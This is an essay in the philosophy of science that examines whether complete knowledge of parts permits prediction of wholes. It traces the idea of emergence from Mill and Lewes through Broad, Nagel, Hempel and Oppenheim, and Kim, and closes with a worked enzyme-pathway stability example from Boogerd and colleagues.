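# Whether complete knowledge of the parts allows prediction of the whole

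## What it means to predict a whole from its parts

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether someone who knew everything about the parts of a thing could predict what the whole would be like before observing it. Anyone who weighs every grain in a pile of sand, and knows that weights add, can calculate the pile's weight without weighing it whole. The properties of water seem harder to predict. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, and both are gases at room temperature, but they combine into a liquid that puts fires out. Someone who had studied each gas only separately would have had no evident reason to expect that. In one long-standing sense of the word, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of the parts. C. D. Broad's *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) defines emergence in roughly this way.

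The dispute was liveliest when biologists and philosophers argued over whether physics and chemistry could explain living things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, mechanists held that an organism's properties follow from the properties and relations of its parts, while vitalists attributed the behaviour of living matter to an additional directing principle or spirit. Emergentists agreed with the mechanists that an organism consists only of ordinary matter, but held that some of its behaviour does not follow from how that matter behaves elsewhere.

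### Parts, arrangement and composition laws

Whether a property of a whole follows from its parts depends on what one counts as the parts, so one has to specify them before answering the question. In 1948, the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim gave the example of a brick wall. The wall's volume is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not the sum of the volumes of its molecules.

The arrangement is the set of relations among the parts. Raking a pile of sand flat changes its height but not its weight, so only the height depends on how the grains are arranged. Electric batteries, which Hempel and Oppenheim also used as an example, are a clearer case. Two 1.5-volt cells give 3 volts when a wire joins them end to end and 1.5 volts when they sit side by side with like poles connected, so nobody can work out the voltage of the set from the voltages of the cells alone.

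A composition law is a rule that takes the properties of the parts, together with their arrangement, and gives a property of the whole. In symbols, if p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the relevant properties of the parts and R is their arrangement, the law is a function f such that

P(whole) = f(p₁, p₂, … pₙ; R).

For the weight of the sand, f is plain addition and does not depend on R. Broad used gravitation as his model of a more interesting case. One law gives the pull between any two particles, which weakens with the square of the distance between them. A second, the composition law, is that the pull of many particles on a single one is the vector sum (a sum that takes direction into account) of the pulls each would exert by itself. The composition law is additional knowledge, because a physicist could know exactly how particles behave in pairs and still not know what happens with three.

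The same is true even of weights. People learned from experience that weights add, as Hempel and Oppenheim insisted, and relativistic physics has shown that this is not strictly correct, though for sand the error is far too small to matter. The deduction base is the body of knowledge about parts, simpler wholes and laws from which a prediction may start. For the pile of sand, it contains the weights of the grains and the law of addition. Without that law, the pile's weight can't be predicted from the weights of the grains. Sand therefore differs from water less than it first appears to, since both predictions require a law connecting the parts to the whole. The law for weight is so familiar that it is easy to overlook.

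### From Mill to Lewes

John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1843, began by observing that causes combine in two ways. In one, which he called the composition of causes, each cause still produces its full effect, as in mechanics. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. This holds even when the causes cancel. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same because the rise and the fall add up to zero.

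Mill's contrasting example was chemistry. The taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid, and water shows "not a trace" of the properties of its two gases. Mill thought that when substances combine chemically, most of the laws they obeyed separately cease to hold and new ones, which he called heteropathic laws, replace them. A change of quantity can be enough to do this. He imagined a body that expands under a certain amount of heat, melts under twice as much and decomposes under three times as much, so that nobody could predict the melting by scaling up the expansion in proportion to the heat.

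The same object can show both modes, since water weighs exactly what its hydrogen and oxygen weighed. Mill returned to this fact later in *A System of Logic*. The gases disappear when water forms and reappear when it breaks up. If the weight had not stayed constant throughout, he argued, people would have seen one thing turning into another and would probably never have thought that water contains the gases at all. In the same passage, he denied that any experiment on hydrogen and oxygen separately, or any knowledge of their laws, could have allowed us to infer that they would produce water.

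Mill allowed that a compound might be predicted from its elements, although what he wrote on living bodies suggests otherwise. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and in his view no knowledge of these could ever tell us that it can taste, because a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was not in the premises. Perhaps this is right about sensations such as taste, but it seems too strong as a general principle. Three rods hinged at their ends make a frame that keeps its shape, and four make a frame that folds sideways. Both results follow from geometry, though neither is a fact about any single rod. The premises must include a law that leads from parts to whole, and elsewhere in the chapter Mill allowed for such a law. He wrote that the actions of a compound will never be the sum of the actions of its elements, but that there may be some constant relation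 between them, and whoever discovered it could foresee a compound before making it. Chemists already had some knowledge of this kind. Berthollet's rule, that two dissolved salts exchange components whenever the exchange can produce an insoluble compound, covers mixtures that no one has yet tried. A property can therefore be predictable without being a sum, and the differences between water and its elements do not by themselves settle whether anyone could have deduced water's properties.

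In *Resultants and Emergents*, a short excerpt from an 1875 work, George Henry Lewes gave Mill's contrast its lasting names. A resultant is a sum or difference of causes acting together. His example is a planet's orbit, which combines motion along a tangent with motion toward the sun. An emergent arises when unlike things act together and the product does not show how each contributed. Adding heat to heat produces more heat, which a thermometer can measure, but adding heat to various substances makes one expand while another melts or crystallizes.

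The new words matched Mill's distinction closely, but Lewes explained it differently. Mill thought the laws themselves change when substances combine, while Lewes thought observers are unable to trace the process. Water certainly comes from its gases, he wrote, but by a process that nobody could yet follow. He hoped a mathematical formula might some day express that process, as quantum mechanics later did in part, but until then water would have to count as an emergent. He even added that every real effect is strictly speaking an emergent, because we never know all the factors with complete accuracy. On that reading, "emergent" describes a gap in somebody's knowledge, and even the sand pile qualifies, since a little damp in the air will alter its weight.

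### Determination, explanation and prediction

Lewes could be certain that water comes from hydrogen and oxygen and still call it an emergent because "the whole follows from the parts" can mean three different things. First, it can mean that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole, so that two wholes with the same parts in the same arrangement cannot differ in the property concerned. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, and whether it holds does not depend on anyone having done any science. Second, it can mean that the parts and their arrangement explain the whole, which requires laws from which somebody can show why the property is present. Third, it can mean that somebody could have predicted the property, that is, derived it before observing any whole of that kind.

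Emergentists do not usually deny that the parts determine the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats some form of dependence on the parts as half of the idea of emergence. It notes that Broad held that the elements of a compound, in their proportions and relations, completely determine its properties, even though no one could deduce those properties from the elements. In *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked whether there is a coherent concept behind this combination of determination and non-deducibility.

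One of Lewes's examples shows how an outcome can be determined even when it cannot be predicted. Gold is unchanged by hydrochloric acid or nitric acid alone, but a mixture of the two turns it into a chloride. The result is the same every time under the same conditions, so the ingredients and the way they come together determine it. Yet a chemist who knew only the results of the two separate trials would have wrongly expected no change in the mixture. The explanation came later. Nitric acid strips electrons from a few gold atoms, chloride from the other acid binds those atoms before they can revert, and the reaction keeps going. This explains the result in terms of the ingredients, though the chemist could not have foreseen it from the two trials alone.

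Scientists can also predict properties they can't yet explain. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev correctly predicted several properties of an undiscovered element and some of its compounds. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886. According to Hempel and Oppenheim, Mendeleev relied on regularities among the known elements. He had no theory of atomic structure to explain those regularities, and he didn't use any knowledge of germanium's parts to make his predictions.

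### Unpredictable in principle and unpredictable by us now

The chemist with the notebook failed for lack of information, which is the reason for most unpredictability. Sometimes data is missing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system can obey strict deterministic laws and still be unpredictable because its later course depends on minute details of its starting state. The missing information can also be a law. Hempel and Oppenheim considered a strip of copper and a strip of zinc standing in sulfuric acid and connected by a wire. Even with a full description of the metals, the acid and the set-up, no one can deduce that an electric current will flow unless the available theory includes laws about how batteries work. In other cases, people have both the data and the laws, but the calculation is too long for anyone to finish. All of these limits apply to particular people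 at a particular time.

Calling a property unpredictable in principle is a much stronger claim. It means that the property would remain unpredictable even if every such limit were gone. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows the whole structure of the physical world and can perform any calculation. He thought even the archangel could not predict what it is like to see blue.

The older writers moved without much warning between claiming that the whole cannot yet be predicted from its parts and claiming that it never can be. Mill wrote that chemists cannot foresee the result of a new combination "at least in the present state of our knowledge", but in the same chapter he wrote that the laws of life will never be deducible from the mere laws of the ingredients.

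Hempel and Oppenheim thought that only the weaker claim made sense. Every prediction uses some theory, so for them, calling a property emergent means only that present theories can't predict it, and future theories may. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that because nobody can derive a property today, nobody ever could. It is less clear that it answers someone who grants that theories improve but holds that the law needed for the prediction could only ever be learned by observing the whole. With such a law, we could predict the properties of every glass of water after the first, but not those of the first. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes at length passages in which C. D. Broad accepts laws of this kind.

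Whether we can predict a whole from its parts depends largely on what we may count as knowledge of the parts. If it includes the fact that hydrogen forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen, then the liquidity of water follows trivially. Hempel and Oppenheim, crediting the logician Kurt Grelling, observed that no whole has emergent properties if such facts are allowed. But almost nothing follows if we may know only what each gas does by itself. Even predicting the weight of water requires a law of addition, which we could not learn by studying a single gas.

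## Broad's and Nagel's requirement of complete knowledge

In "Mechanism and Its Alternatives", the second chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad looked for a middle course between allowing too much knowledge of the parts and allowing too little. He considered a whole, R(A, B, C), whose constituents A, B and C stand in a relation R to one another. In common salt, the constituents are sodium and chlorine, and R is the way they combine. Every whole with constituents of the kinds A, B and C in a relation of the kind R has certain characteristic properties, but the same constituents can also occur in wholes where the relation is different. If the characteristic properties are emergent, nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that lack the form R(A, B, C). A mechanist, in Broad's sense, accepts all of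 this except the claim that the properties cannot be deduced.

In a clearer wording two pages earlier, Broad allowed the predictor to know the proportions and arrangement of the components in the whole as well. Someone trying to predict the behaviour of salt may examine sodium, chlorine, sodium sulphate and silver chloride without limit, and may know how salt is put together, but may not examine any salt. As far as anyone knew in 1925, this was not enough to deduce how salt behaves. Broad offered salt only as an illustration, and admitted that he had no conclusive example of emergence, since it was controversial whether the theory was true of anything.

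### Why the predictor may consult other wholes

The clause about other wholes is there because knowledge of isolated parts is never enough. Broad gave the simple example of two taps running into a tank. Even if we know how much water each delivers in a minute when it runs alone, it does not follow that the two together will deliver the sum. If both taps draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the total will differ slightly from the sum even if each tap delivers as much as before, because the water changes volume on mixing. Adding the two figures relies on a composition law, just as adding the weights of the sand grains did.

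According to Broad, a prediction that seems to need only knowledge of the parts also rests on a "suppressed premise" that a general law found by examining other wholes holds for the new one too. If Broad had limited the predictor to knowledge of isolated parts, every whole would have counted as emergent, and the term would not have distinguished some wholes from others. Because he also allows knowledge gained from other wholes, a clock is not emergent. A man who has never seen one can work out how it will run if he knows its construction and has learned about springs and rigid bodies from other machines.

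The restriction to wholes that lack the form R(A, B, C) excludes the trivial deductions that Grelling pointed to, such as one that starts from the fact that silver combines with chlorine to form something with the properties of silver chloride. Broad saw the difficulty and described it in two ways. One can say that silver has "latent" properties that show only when chlorine is present, so nobody knows all of silver's properties beforehand. Or one can use "property" only for what silver does by itself, and say that the missing knowledge is a law of composition. Broad thought the choice mattered little, because either way the chemist has to look at the compound.

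A whole is emergent, then, because its law cannot be derived from other laws. Broad called the law for silver chloride "unique and ultimate", so far as anyone knew. He meant that it was not a special case of a general law for all compounds, and that chemists could not get it by combining a law for all silver compounds with one for all chlorine compounds. They could discover it only by studying samples of silver chloride, and could extend it only to other samples of silver chloride.

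This was probably too strong even for the chemistry of the time. Broad allowed that chemists have many general laws, such as the one that compounds containing a certain group of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms are acidic. He also described finding such laws by keeping the structure fixed, replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine, and observing how the properties vary. A chemist who knew enough such series might make a fair guess at some properties of a chloride nobody had yet prepared. Hempel and Oppenheim used Mendeleev's predictions about germanium and its compounds against this passage. Broad could answer that such regularities cover only some properties, and that chemists had to learn them from compounds in the first place. The second point does not help him, because his own definition permits the use of other compounds.

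Broad wrote "even in theory" to set aside the difficulty of the mathematics and our inability to see atoms, neither of which would hamper his archangel. If a mechanistic theory of chemistry is true, the archangel could deduce from the structure of atoms that nitrogen and hydrogen combine under an electric discharge, that the product has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could not deduce that ammonia smells as it does. At most he could predict certain changes in the nose and the nerves, and someone would have to tell him that a smell goes with them. If chemistry itself is emergent, the archangel, like a human chemist, could not predict the properties of silver chloride without observing samples of it.

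Broad called a law that ties a non-deducible property to a certain composition "trans-ordinal", because it connects one order of things with the next order up. He thought the power of living bodies to reproduce might need such a law, but much about the beating of the heart might not, since it could follow from the body's structure together with physics and chemistry learned elsewhere. He left it to scientists to find out whether chemistry and life need such laws. Smells, colours and the like were the only cases in which he was certain that the laws are emergent.

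### Nagel's restatement and his argument

Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), put the same idea in more general terms. An object O consists of elements a₁, …, aₙ in a relation R, and has a set of properties P. Suppose we know every property the elements have in isolation, every property of the other complexes they form, with or without further elements, and how the elements behave in those complexes. A property in P is emergent if we still cannot deduce that an object with that property will form when the elements stand in R.

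Nagel examined the requirement of complete knowledge as a view held by others. He put the phrase "complete knowledge" in quotation marks, attributed it to "proponents of the doctrine of emergence", and set out its consequences "according to the doctrine". Elsewhere in the chapter he misquoted Broad's earlier wording, printing "properties" where Broad had let the predictor know the "proportions" of the components in the whole. The slip matters because a predictor who knows the properties that sodium and chlorine have inside salt knows much more than one who knows only how much of each there is.

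Nagel's own view comes out in an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. People deduce statements from other statements. They do not deduce properties from properties.
2. Apart from some irrelevant exceptions, a valid deduction cannot have a descriptive term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises.
3. Statements about a whole may contain terms that are missing from the statements about its parts. "Water is translucent" does not follow from any set of statements about hydrogen and oxygen in which the words "water" and "translucent" never occur.
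4. Nobody can find out the natures of atoms by inspecting them. Physicists state those natures in a theory, and from time to time they replace the theory.
5. Therefore a property is emergent only relative to some particular theory, and may cease to be so relative to the next.

Nagel's main evidence is the history of atomic theory. John Dalton revived the idea of atoms early in the nineteenth century to explain why substances combine in fixed proportions. He gave atoms few properties, and nobody could use his theory to explain why an atom of one element binds a certain number of atoms of another. Later physicists gave atoms a different structure and could explain much more. Nagel thought that fifty years before he wrote, it was correct to say that the laws of chemistry could not be deduced from the accepted physics of the atom. This was no longer correct once physicists had quantum theory,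 though they still faced mathematical difficulties. A claim that something is irreducible therefore needs a date, because it depends on the theory accepted at the time.

Nagel also used the clock example to make the opposite point. Someone who knows only mechanics can predict how the hands will move, but not how the clock's temperature will change or what magnetic forces its moving parts will produce. Nagel thought only custom stops us from calling these properties emergent relative to mechanics. He explained the archangel's inability to predict the smell of ammonia in the same way. Even an archangel must follow the rules of deduction, and so can't draw conclusions about smells from a theory that has no terms for them.

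The third premise matters less than Nagel's examples suggest. In the case of the taps, the premises and the conclusion share all their terms (taps, minutes and cubic centimetres of water), but the conclusion does not follow because a law is missing. Nagel's position covers such cases, since he said that a statement about a whole can be deduced only with a suitable theory of its constituents. But an argument from vocabulary alone would not establish his position.

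### Temperature and the two conditions for reduction

A term that is missing from the premises must be supplied, and Nagel worked out how in his account of reduction. By reduction he meant explaining the laws of one science by the theory of another. His example is the Boyle–Charles law for gases, pV = kT, where p is pressure, V is volume, T is absolute temperature and k is a constant for a given mass of gas. The theory used to explain this law treats a gas as a collection of tiny elastic molecules that obey Newton's laws, and it contains no term for temperature.

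The calculation is short if the gas is in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule of mass m that strikes a wall head-on at speed u and bounces back gives the wall a momentum of 2mu. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/u, so its average push is mu²/L. If the molecules move equally in all three directions, the average of u² is one third of the average squared speed. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

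pV = 2E/3,

where E is the total kinetic energy of the molecules, that is, their mean energy times their number. This resembles the gas law but says nothing of temperature. To get the law itself, one has to add the postulate that 2E/3 = kT, which ties temperature to molecular motion: if the mean kinetic energy of the molecules doubles, so does the absolute temperature. Then pV = kT follows immediately.

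Nagel drew two general conditions from this. Connectability requires assumptions that link each term missing from the explaining theory to something the theory does have terms for. Derivability requires that the laws of the other science follow logically from the explaining theory and these assumptions. Derivability ensures connectability, but the reverse does not hold, because a link may run in only one direction ("if B, then A"), and then one term cannot replace the other wherever it occurs.

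The linking postulate is not true by the meaning of its words, since people measured temperature with thermometers long before they knew anything about molecules. Nagel allowed that physicists may treat it either as a convention that connects the theory with experiment or as a hypothesis. It is a hypothesis if they can calculate the energy of the molecules another way, for instance from the gas's viscosity, and compare the result with the temperature. He held that redefining "temperature" as molecular energy does not remove the need for the postulate, because the sentence one can deduce from the new definition only looks like the gas law, which is about what thermometers measure.

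Nagel wrote that the need to introduce such a postulate as an independent assumption is perhaps the central thesis of the doctrine of emergence. He accepted the doctrine as a truth about which statements follow from which, and added that it holds in physics as much as in biology. He also thought that deduction was not enough, since anyone can deduce a law from premises made up for the purpose. The explaining theory also needs evidence of its own, preferably from several fields, and it should bring together laws that had seemed unrelated.

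### Hempel and Oppenheim's earlier version

Thirteen years before Nagel's book, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments*, compared calling an event unpredictable with calling a straight line parallel. Neither description makes sense until one says what the event is unpredictable from or what the line is parallel to. Astronomers can predict an eclipse of the moon from the laws of mechanics and some optics if they also have the positions and speeds of the bodies at some moment, but not from the laws alone.

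In the article that Miller had criticised, they defined emergence as relative to three things: a theory, a choice of what counts as a part, and a set of attributes of the parts. A characteristic of a whole is emergent if nobody can use that theory to deduce it from a full account of those attributes of the parts. Their example was sarcolactic acid, which in solution rotates the plane of polarised light. A chemist who knows only the chemical characteristics of the acid's elements cannot predict this. A chemist who knows that the acid's molecule contains a carbon atom with four different atoms or groups attached can predict it, but only with a law about such atoms.

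Hempel and Oppenheim's set of attributes excludes the attribute of forming this very whole when suitably combined, as Broad's wording about wholes of another form does. Nagel does not list attributes separately, because he holds that a theory of the elements already settles what properties they have. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that if physics has no terms for biological facts, those facts are trivially emergent relative to physics. To get a more interesting claim, they added every known law connecting physics and chemistry with biology to the theory, and asked what still could not be deduced. For Nagel, by contrast, the need to add such laws was itself the sound part of the doctrine of emergence.

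In the philosophy of physics, Butterfield (2011) calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to some appropriate comparison class. Like Nagel, he treats reduction as deduction, and he argues that the same behaviour can be both emergent and deducible. Broad, by contrast, held that deducing a property would show that it had never been emergent.

### Whether emergence belongs to nature or to theories

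On Nagel's view, a property of silver chloride can stop being emergent without any change in silver chloride, because emergence is relative to accepted theory and a physicist may publish a better theory of the atom. Broad was asking whether the properties of silver chloride follow from a more general law, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anybody finds that law. If quantum theory supplies such a law, the properties were never emergent, and salt and silver chloride were bad examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Broad as using an epistemological criterion, one about what somebody could deduce, for a condition he meant to be metaphysical. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, complained that philosophers such as Hempel and Nagel had kept only a largely trivial part of the idea of emergence.

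The psychologist William McDougall argued that if chemists could not predict the properties of water, they simply did not know enough about hydrogen and oxygen. Nagel replied, fairly convincingly, that whether one statement follows from others is a matter of logic and does not depend on how much anybody knows, so emergence in his sense is not just ignorance. If a later theory does yield the statement, it remains true that the earlier one did not. A lucky guess would not count as a prediction, because "predict" here means "deduce". But nobody is in a position to claim that no theory whatever could yield the property, because we know the natures of atoms only through theories, and we can't survey in advance all the theories that physicists might come up with.

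This makes the larger claim hard to establish, but not meaningless. Scientists state every law of nature in the terms of some theory, but they don't conclude that the behaviour of gases depends on which theory they hold. Nagel made the same distinction when he discussed whether laws of nature might change over time. He pointed out that when physicists replaced the Boyle–Charles law with a more accurate equation, nobody took this to mean that gases had begun to behave differently. The same distinction applies to deducibility. If there is a true and complete account of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, the law for silver chloride either follows from it or does not. This is still a relation between statements, as Nagel wanted, but it doesn't depend on which theory scientists hold at a given time.

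It is hard to say what a complete account of the parts should include. If it may include any truth, it will include the law for silver chloride, and nothing will be emergent. Broad's definition allows anything one could learn without observing that kind of whole. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British emergentists held that empirical evidence alone should decide whether something is emergent. Evidence can bear on Broad's question, since a successful deduction refutes a claim of emergence, but a failed deduction shows much less, because people may not have thought of the right law yet.

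### Kim's functional definitions

Nagel's connecting postulates raise a further problem. Suppose we add to chemistry and physiology the law that certain changes in the nose go with the smell of ammonia. The smell now follows from the premises, and by Nagel's two conditions we may have a reduction. But the archangel could not have known this law without being told. Kim argued that such laws, which philosophers call bridge laws, are among the things the emergentists wanted explained. A reduction that assumes pain occurs with a certain state of the nerves does not explain why pain occurs with it, rather than an itch or nothing at all. Someone who believes that minds are distinct from bodies and merely change in parallel with them could accept every bridge law.

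Kim therefore distinguished inductive from theoretical prediction. In inductive prediction, we expect a property because it has appeared every time a system had a certain microscopic structure. Emergent properties can be predicted this way too. Emergentists deny that they can be predicted theoretically, using only knowledge of the structure and the laws governing its constituents. A bridge law adds to that knowledge, so a prediction that relies on one is only inductive.

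Kim's own standard replaces the bridge law with a definition. The first step is to define the property by its causes and effects. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. The second step is to find what does this, which turned out to be DNA, and the third is to explain how DNA does it. No bridge law is then needed to connect genes to DNA, because being a gene just is having that causal role. Kim counts a property as reducible in principle if it can be defined this way, even if the other two steps are left to research, and as emergent if it cannot.

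Temperature shows how the two standards differ. Suppose we define the temperature of a gas as whatever makes mercury rise in a thermometer, passes from hot bodies to cold ones, and so on. If physicists can show that molecular energy does these things, they need no separate postulate to connect temperature with molecular energy. This definition stays much closer to what people already meant by "temperature" than the one Nagel warned against, which defines temperature as molecular energy and so changes the word's meaning.

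Still, someone has to decide what the definition includes, and Kim conceded that the line between what defines a property and what we have merely discovered about it is vague and can shift. Suppose pain is defined as whatever state is caused by tissue damage and causes wincing and groaning. Then physiologists can in principle predict who will be in pain. But if that definition leaves out how pain feels, they have predicted something other than pain. Kim inclined to think that it does leave this out. He thought the early emergentists had mostly been wrong about chemistry and biology, and that the felt qualities of experience were the most promising candidates for emergence. His position is close to Broad's on the smell of ammonia, though the argument depends on whether feelings can be defined by their causes and effects.

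Kim's predictor also starts with more knowledge than Broad's. Kim assumes a complete description of the system's microscopic structure and the laws that govern everything in it. He does not ask whether anyone could have learned those laws from other systems. If the particles in silver chloride obeyed a law that held nowhere else, a chemist who knew that law might deduce that the compound barely dissolves in water. That property would then not be emergent by Kim's standard, but it would be by Broad's, because studying other compounds could not have revealed the law. Later writers describe this difference by separating a vertical condition, which concerns inferring the whole from the parts as they behave inside it, from a horizontal condition, which concerns inferring how the parts behave inside the whole from how they behave elsewhere.

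## Which other combinations of the parts may be consulted

Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005) introduced the vertical and horizontal conditions in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*. They believed that everything a living cell does can be explained mechanistically, using only what the parts do inside the cell, and that some of what it does is nevertheless emergent. To hold both views, they had to divide Broad's definition in two.

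Broad's predictor knows the properties the parts have outside the whole and wants to predict a property of the whole. She has to work out how the parts will behave inside it, then what the whole will be like if they behave that way, and she can fail at either step. A property of the whole meets the horizontal condition if it depends on properties the parts have inside the whole that do not follow, even in principle, from those they have in isolation or in other wholes. It meets the vertical condition if it does not follow, even in principle, from the properties the parts have inside the whole, their relations to one another and the relevant laws.

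For Broad, the smell of ammonia met the vertical condition. Silver chloride would meet the horizontal one if its particles obeyed a law of their own. The definition needs the words "depends on", which Boogerd and colleagues do not always include, because even if sodium behaved inside salt in a way nobody could have foreseen, the salt would still weigh as much as its sodium and chlorine.

Broad described the horizontal condition better in a 1919 article, published six years before his book. He treated the chemical behaviour of a compound A as a function of its atoms, their structure and the state of its surroundings. Chemists know that the behaviour stays the same or changes in familiar ways over a wide range of surroundings. The surroundings inside an organism may lie far outside that range, and Broad thought it would then be no surprise if A did something new. Whether the predictor can foresee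 this depends on which surroundings she has been able to study, and so on which other wholes she may consult.

### Four deduction bases

Boogerd and colleagues allow the predictor to know the laws of nature, the parts and the structure of the whole. They then consider four rules about where she may have observed the parts: in wholes more complex than the one in question, in wholes up to the same complexity, only in simpler wholes, or only in isolation.

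They think that consulting more complex wholes makes emergence impossible. A complete explanation of a cell already includes an explanation of each pathway in it, so a predictor who has explained the cell has also explained the pathways. They reject consulting equally complex wholes for a similar reason. Some of these will be nearly identical to the whole in question, and the parts will behave almost exactly the same way in both.

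Restricting the predictor to the parts alone has the opposite result, because without the law that weights add, even the weight of a sand pile would be emergent. The predictor can't assume that everything adds, because two cups of water at 40 degrees make a jug at 40 degrees, not 80. In their view, only the rule that allows simpler wholes leaves a real question, because under that rule some properties might be deducible and others not.

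They argue, much as Nagel did in answering McDougall, that this does not make emergence a matter of ignorance, since the predictor may know all about the more complex wholes and not use that knowledge.

Their reasons for excluding the richer bases are less convincing. The argument about more complex wholes applies only to those that contain the whole in question. Their own example of a more complex whole has the parts A, C, D and F. Because it lacks B, it cannot contain R(A, B, C) and so does not reveal the answer.

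Excluding such wholes also makes salt emergent for the same trivial reason as the weight of sand, if complexity is measured by the number of parts. A unit of salt consists of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, and only a single atom is simpler, so a predictor limited to simpler wholes has only the parts alone. She may not look at sodium sulphate, which has seven atoms in its formula, although Broad expressly allowed it. Boogerd and colleagues say that complexity really depends on structure and interactions, and that they count parts only for convenience, but they offer no other measure. They also point out that Broad wavered. He let the predictor use silver chloride, which is as complex as salt, but on the same page wrote of "other wholes of a simpler kind".

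It would be better to let the predictor consult any whole that does not contain the combination she is trying to predict. This is close to Broad's wording and requires no measure of complexity. Smaller combinations are still natural ones to consult when a whole has three or more parts, as the paper's main example does.

### A pathway of three enzymes

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and a metabolite is a small molecule that such reactions make or use up. In the example, enzyme 1 turns metabolite X0 into X1, enzyme 2 turns X1 into X2, and enzyme 3 turns X2 into X3. The surroundings keep the concentrations of X0 and X3 constant, while those of X1 and X2 can vary. If v1, v2 and v3 are the rates of the three reactions, then

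dX1/dt = v1 − v2 and dX2/dt = v2 − v3.

In each equation, the rate at which a metabolite accumulates is the rate at which one enzyme makes it minus the rate at which the next enzyme uses it up. The pathway is in a steady state when all three enzyme rates are equal.

Boogerd and colleagues divide the pathway into two subsystems. In one, an experimenter holds X2 constant and lets X1 vary between enzymes 1 and 2. In the other, the experimenter holds X1 constant and lets X2 vary between enzymes 2 and 3. They ask whether each subsystem returns to its steady state after a small disturbance, and whether the whole pathway does. The answers depend on how much each rate changes when a concentration changes slightly. They give the general conditions in symbols. The following numbers are only an illustration and do not describe any real enzymes:

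∂v1/∂X1 = 0, ∂v2/∂X1 = 1, ∂v2/∂X2 = −0.5, ∂v3/∂X2 = 0.5.

Extra X1 speeds up enzyme 2 and has no effect on enzyme 1. Extra X2 slows the enzyme that makes it and speeds up the enzyme that uses it. Let x1 and x2 be small departures of X1 and X2 from the steady state. With X2 constant, dx1/dt = (0 − 1)x1 = −x1. With X1 constant, dx2/dt = (−0.5 − 0.5)x2 = −x2. Each subsystem returns to its steady state at a rate of −1, so about 37 percent of a disturbance is left after one unit of time.

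In the whole pathway both metabolites vary at once, and one more number matters: the response of enzyme 1 to X2, or s = ∂v1/∂X2. The equations become

dx1/dt = −x1 + (s + 0.5)x2 and dx2/dt = x1 − x2.

The eigenvalues of this pair of equations, −1 ± √(s + 0.5), are the rates at which its two basic patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. If s = 0.2, they are about −0.16 and −1.84. Both are negative, so every small disturbance dies out, though one pattern does so slowly. If s = 1, they are about 0.22 and −2.22. The first is positive, so one pattern grows and the pathway leaves its steady state.

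Following a disturbance around the loop shows why. If an experimenter holds X1 one unit higher, X2 settles one unit higher. If X2 is held one unit higher, X1 settles s + 0.5 units higher, because enzyme 1 makes more X1 and enzyme 2 removes less. When s = 0.2, a disturbance of one unit comes back as 0.7 units and fades. When s = 1, it comes back as 1.5 units and grows. The change from fading to growing occurs at s = 0.5.

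In general, two stable subsystems can form an unstable whole if they affect each other strongly enough compared with how strongly each corrects itself. The influence must go both ways. If X2 had no net effect on X1, both eigenvalues would be −1 and the whole would be as stable as its parts. Boogerd and colleagues conclude that no one can predict the behaviour of the whole by studying the simpler subsystems, and that the whole's instability is therefore emergent by the horizontal condition.

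The numbers also weaken their argument against equally complex wholes. A pathway with s = 0.49 is nearly identical to one with s = 0.51, but only the first is stable. Someone who had watched the first could not assume the second would behave the same way. She would need to know the rule that relates stability to s, and then she could predict the second pathway without having watched the first.

### What the rate laws allow us to predict

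The instability depends on s, which is a property of enzyme 1 and X2. A biochemist could find s without the other two enzymes by putting enzyme 1 in a test tube with fixed amounts of X0 and X1, adding different amounts of X2, and measuring how fast the reaction goes. The result is part of the enzyme's rate law, an equation that gives the speed of its reaction at any concentrations of the substances that affect it. The calculation above derives the instability from the three rate laws and the order of the reactions.

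Boogerd and colleagues give a rate law of this kind themselves. In a longer pathway of five enzymes, metabolite X4 slows enzyme 1, and their equation includes the factor

1/(1 + X4/K),

where K measures how tightly X4 binds. When X4 equals K, the reaction runs at half speed, and when X4 is three times K, at a quarter. They say that all the constants in such an equation "can be measured in vitro", that is, outside the living cell. They even say that the properties of a bacterium's enzymes, which biochemists can describe in isolation, determine everything the bacterium is capable of doing. It is hard to see how this leaves the instability of three enzymes unpredictable.

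The predictor does not need to study enzyme 1 by itself. An experimenter who holds X2 constant in the first subsystem can also hold it at a different level and see where X1 settles. This gives s + 0.5, and the same procedure on the other subsystem gives the remaining number. If she knew only that each subsystem was stable, she could not tell whether the whole would be, which is a useful warning to biologists. But Broad's definition allows her the most complete knowledge of simpler wholes, including how they respond when their surroundings change.

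Enzyme 1's response to X2 can count as a property of enzyme 1 because someone who has never seen the pathway can measure it. Enzyme 1's power to form an unstable pathway with enzymes 2 and 3 is different, since that power is just the prediction restated as a property of the enzyme. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, describes an objection by the philosopher Elanor Taylor that relies on powers of this second kind. Each part of any whole can combine with the others to produce the whole's supposedly emergent property, and if the predictor may know this about the parts, nothing is emergent. Grelling had made much the same point about hydrogen and oxygen.

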